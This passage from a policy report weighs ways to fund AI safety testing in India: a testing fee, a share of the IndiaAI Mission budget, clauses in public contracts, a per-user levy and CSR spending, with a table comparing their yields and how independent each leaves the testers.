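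The United States objected to the 2% levy because it exempted Indian companies. American trade officials identified 119 companies likely to owe it, 86 of them American. In January 2021 they declared the levy discriminatory, and that June they announced 25% tariffs on about $120 million of Indian goods a year but immediately suspended them. The two governments reached a truce in November. India abolished the 2% levy in August 2024 and the advertising levy on 1 April 2025, the day before President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

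American pressure was probably not the only reason India repealed the 2% levy, because the Indian government also said the levy was ambiguous and hard to comply with. But the episode is strong evidence that the US government would resist a new charge aimed at American AI companies. At the 2026 summit, India and the United States pledged to favour regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction, according to The Asia Group. A smaller country that exports less to America might be less exposed to tariffs, but an AI company could leave its market more easily.

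A testing fee would be easier to defend than a tax. India could charge every developer with more than a certain number of users, including Sarvam, only the cost of testing its models. American drug companies have paid similar fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. The agency, rather than the company, chooses the reviewers, but critics say the fees make the agency too concerned with pleasing the industry. India would need a new law to make the fee compulsory. It would also need to guarantee that the proceeds went to testers, because taxes and most fees otherwise go into the government's general account.

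### Corporate giving in India

India's Companies Act of 2013, as passed, also requires a company to spend 2% of its average profits on corporate social responsibility (CSR) if it has a net worth of at least ₹500 crore, turnover of at least ₹1,000 crore or net profit of at least ₹5 crore. Companies spent about ₹35,000 crore on CSR in 2023–24. One-thousandth of that would be ₹35 crore, more than eight times India's yearly average for AI safety.

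The law does not name AI safety as a permitted cause, but some of the work should qualify. Companies may fund scientific and technical research at public universities and the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) if it serves the United Nations' development goals. A project at IIT Madras on safe health advice fits well. A project at a private university has a weaker claim, but it may qualify if the government already funds it. Testing a maternal-health chatbot might also count as promoting healthcare. Research on whether advanced models deceive their testers is harder to connect to a development goal, so a cautious company would probably fund it at an IIT rather than at an independent laboratory.

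A company cannot count its normal business as CSR. Infosys, for example, could not claim the cost of testing an AI product that it sells to banks. An independent charity usually needs a three-year record in similar work to receive CSR money. This would exclude the young group of Marathi testers in Pune, as the foreign-funding rules also do, but the group could work under an established university or charity until it qualified. It would not need foreign-funding approvals for rupee donations from Indian companies.

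The larger difficulty is persuading companies to give. A steelmaker can get publicity by opening a school near its plant, but few people will notice that a chatbot has stopped giving bad advice about insulin. Technology companies understand the problem better but may have a conflict of interest. For example, Infosys partners with Anthropic, and a Tata company is to supply OpenAI with data-centre capacity. A donation from a cement company or a bank would leave testers freer to criticise either developer's models, though a bank should not fund tests of its own loan software.

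Companies could give to a safety fund inside the National Research Foundation, and scientists could then choose the projects without the companies' involvement. According to Takshashila, the foundation is supposed to invest ₹50,000 crore over five years. The government will contribute ₹14,000 crore and expects the remaining ₹36,000 crore from companies, philanthropists and others. The ₹36,000 crore is only a target, and meeting it from CSR alone would take about a fifth of all CSR spending every year, at the 2023–24 level.

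India Education Diary's *AI Sovereignty needs R&D focus* (2026) reports an estimate by Primus Partners, an Indian consultancy, that letting companies spend corporate social responsibility (CSR) money on research and development could bring ₹4,000 crore into private research. This presumably means widening the present rules, which favour public institutions. Primus Partners is mainly concerned about India's dependence on foreign AI, so most of the money would probably go towards building systems unless the new rule mentioned testing.

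### Comparing the tools

The yields in the table are illustrative, because each depends on a rate or number of projects that the government or donors would have to choose.

| Tool | Possible yield per year | Time to first money | Independence from tested companies | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the IndiaAI Mission's outlay | ₹21 crore | next budget | high, except when testing the government's own systems | low |
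| Testing in public contracts, for 50 new systems a year | ₹28 crore | months, for new tenders | high if the buyer chooses the tester | low |
| Shared testing fund under the New Delhi commitments | ₹27.5 crore for one full round | months, if companies agree | moderate, since they can stop paying | very low |
| Levy of ₹1 per user | ₹17 crore | probably years | high if law sets the rate | high |
| 0.1% of CSR spending | ₹35 crore | within a year, for public universities | depends on the donor | low for IITs, higher for new groups |

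Every option would raise several times what India now budgets for safety, at rates the payers would barely notice. The amounts are fairly similar, so speed and independence are better reasons for choosing between them. The levy is the worst option because it would raise less than a small share of CSR spending would, and it would risk a trade dispute.

Testing in public contracts has the clearest connection to harm, because the money goes to systems the government is about to use and the buyer can refuse a bad one. It would also be useful in countries without an AI programme, since a health ministry in Malawi can put the same clause into a contract. But a testing organisation paid only through contracts has no income between them and may lose its Assamese speakers to other jobs. The fixed share is the best source of steady income, because it can pay permanent staff while departments pay for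 individual tests.

Neither of these would cover a chatbot that people use privately on their phones. To test those chatbots, India would have to rely on company money or spend part of the fixed share on tests that no supplier requested. A sensible first step would be to ask the New Delhi signatories to pay for one round of tests before the Geneva summit. If they refused to pay $230,000 each, the government would have a stronger case for a compulsory fee.
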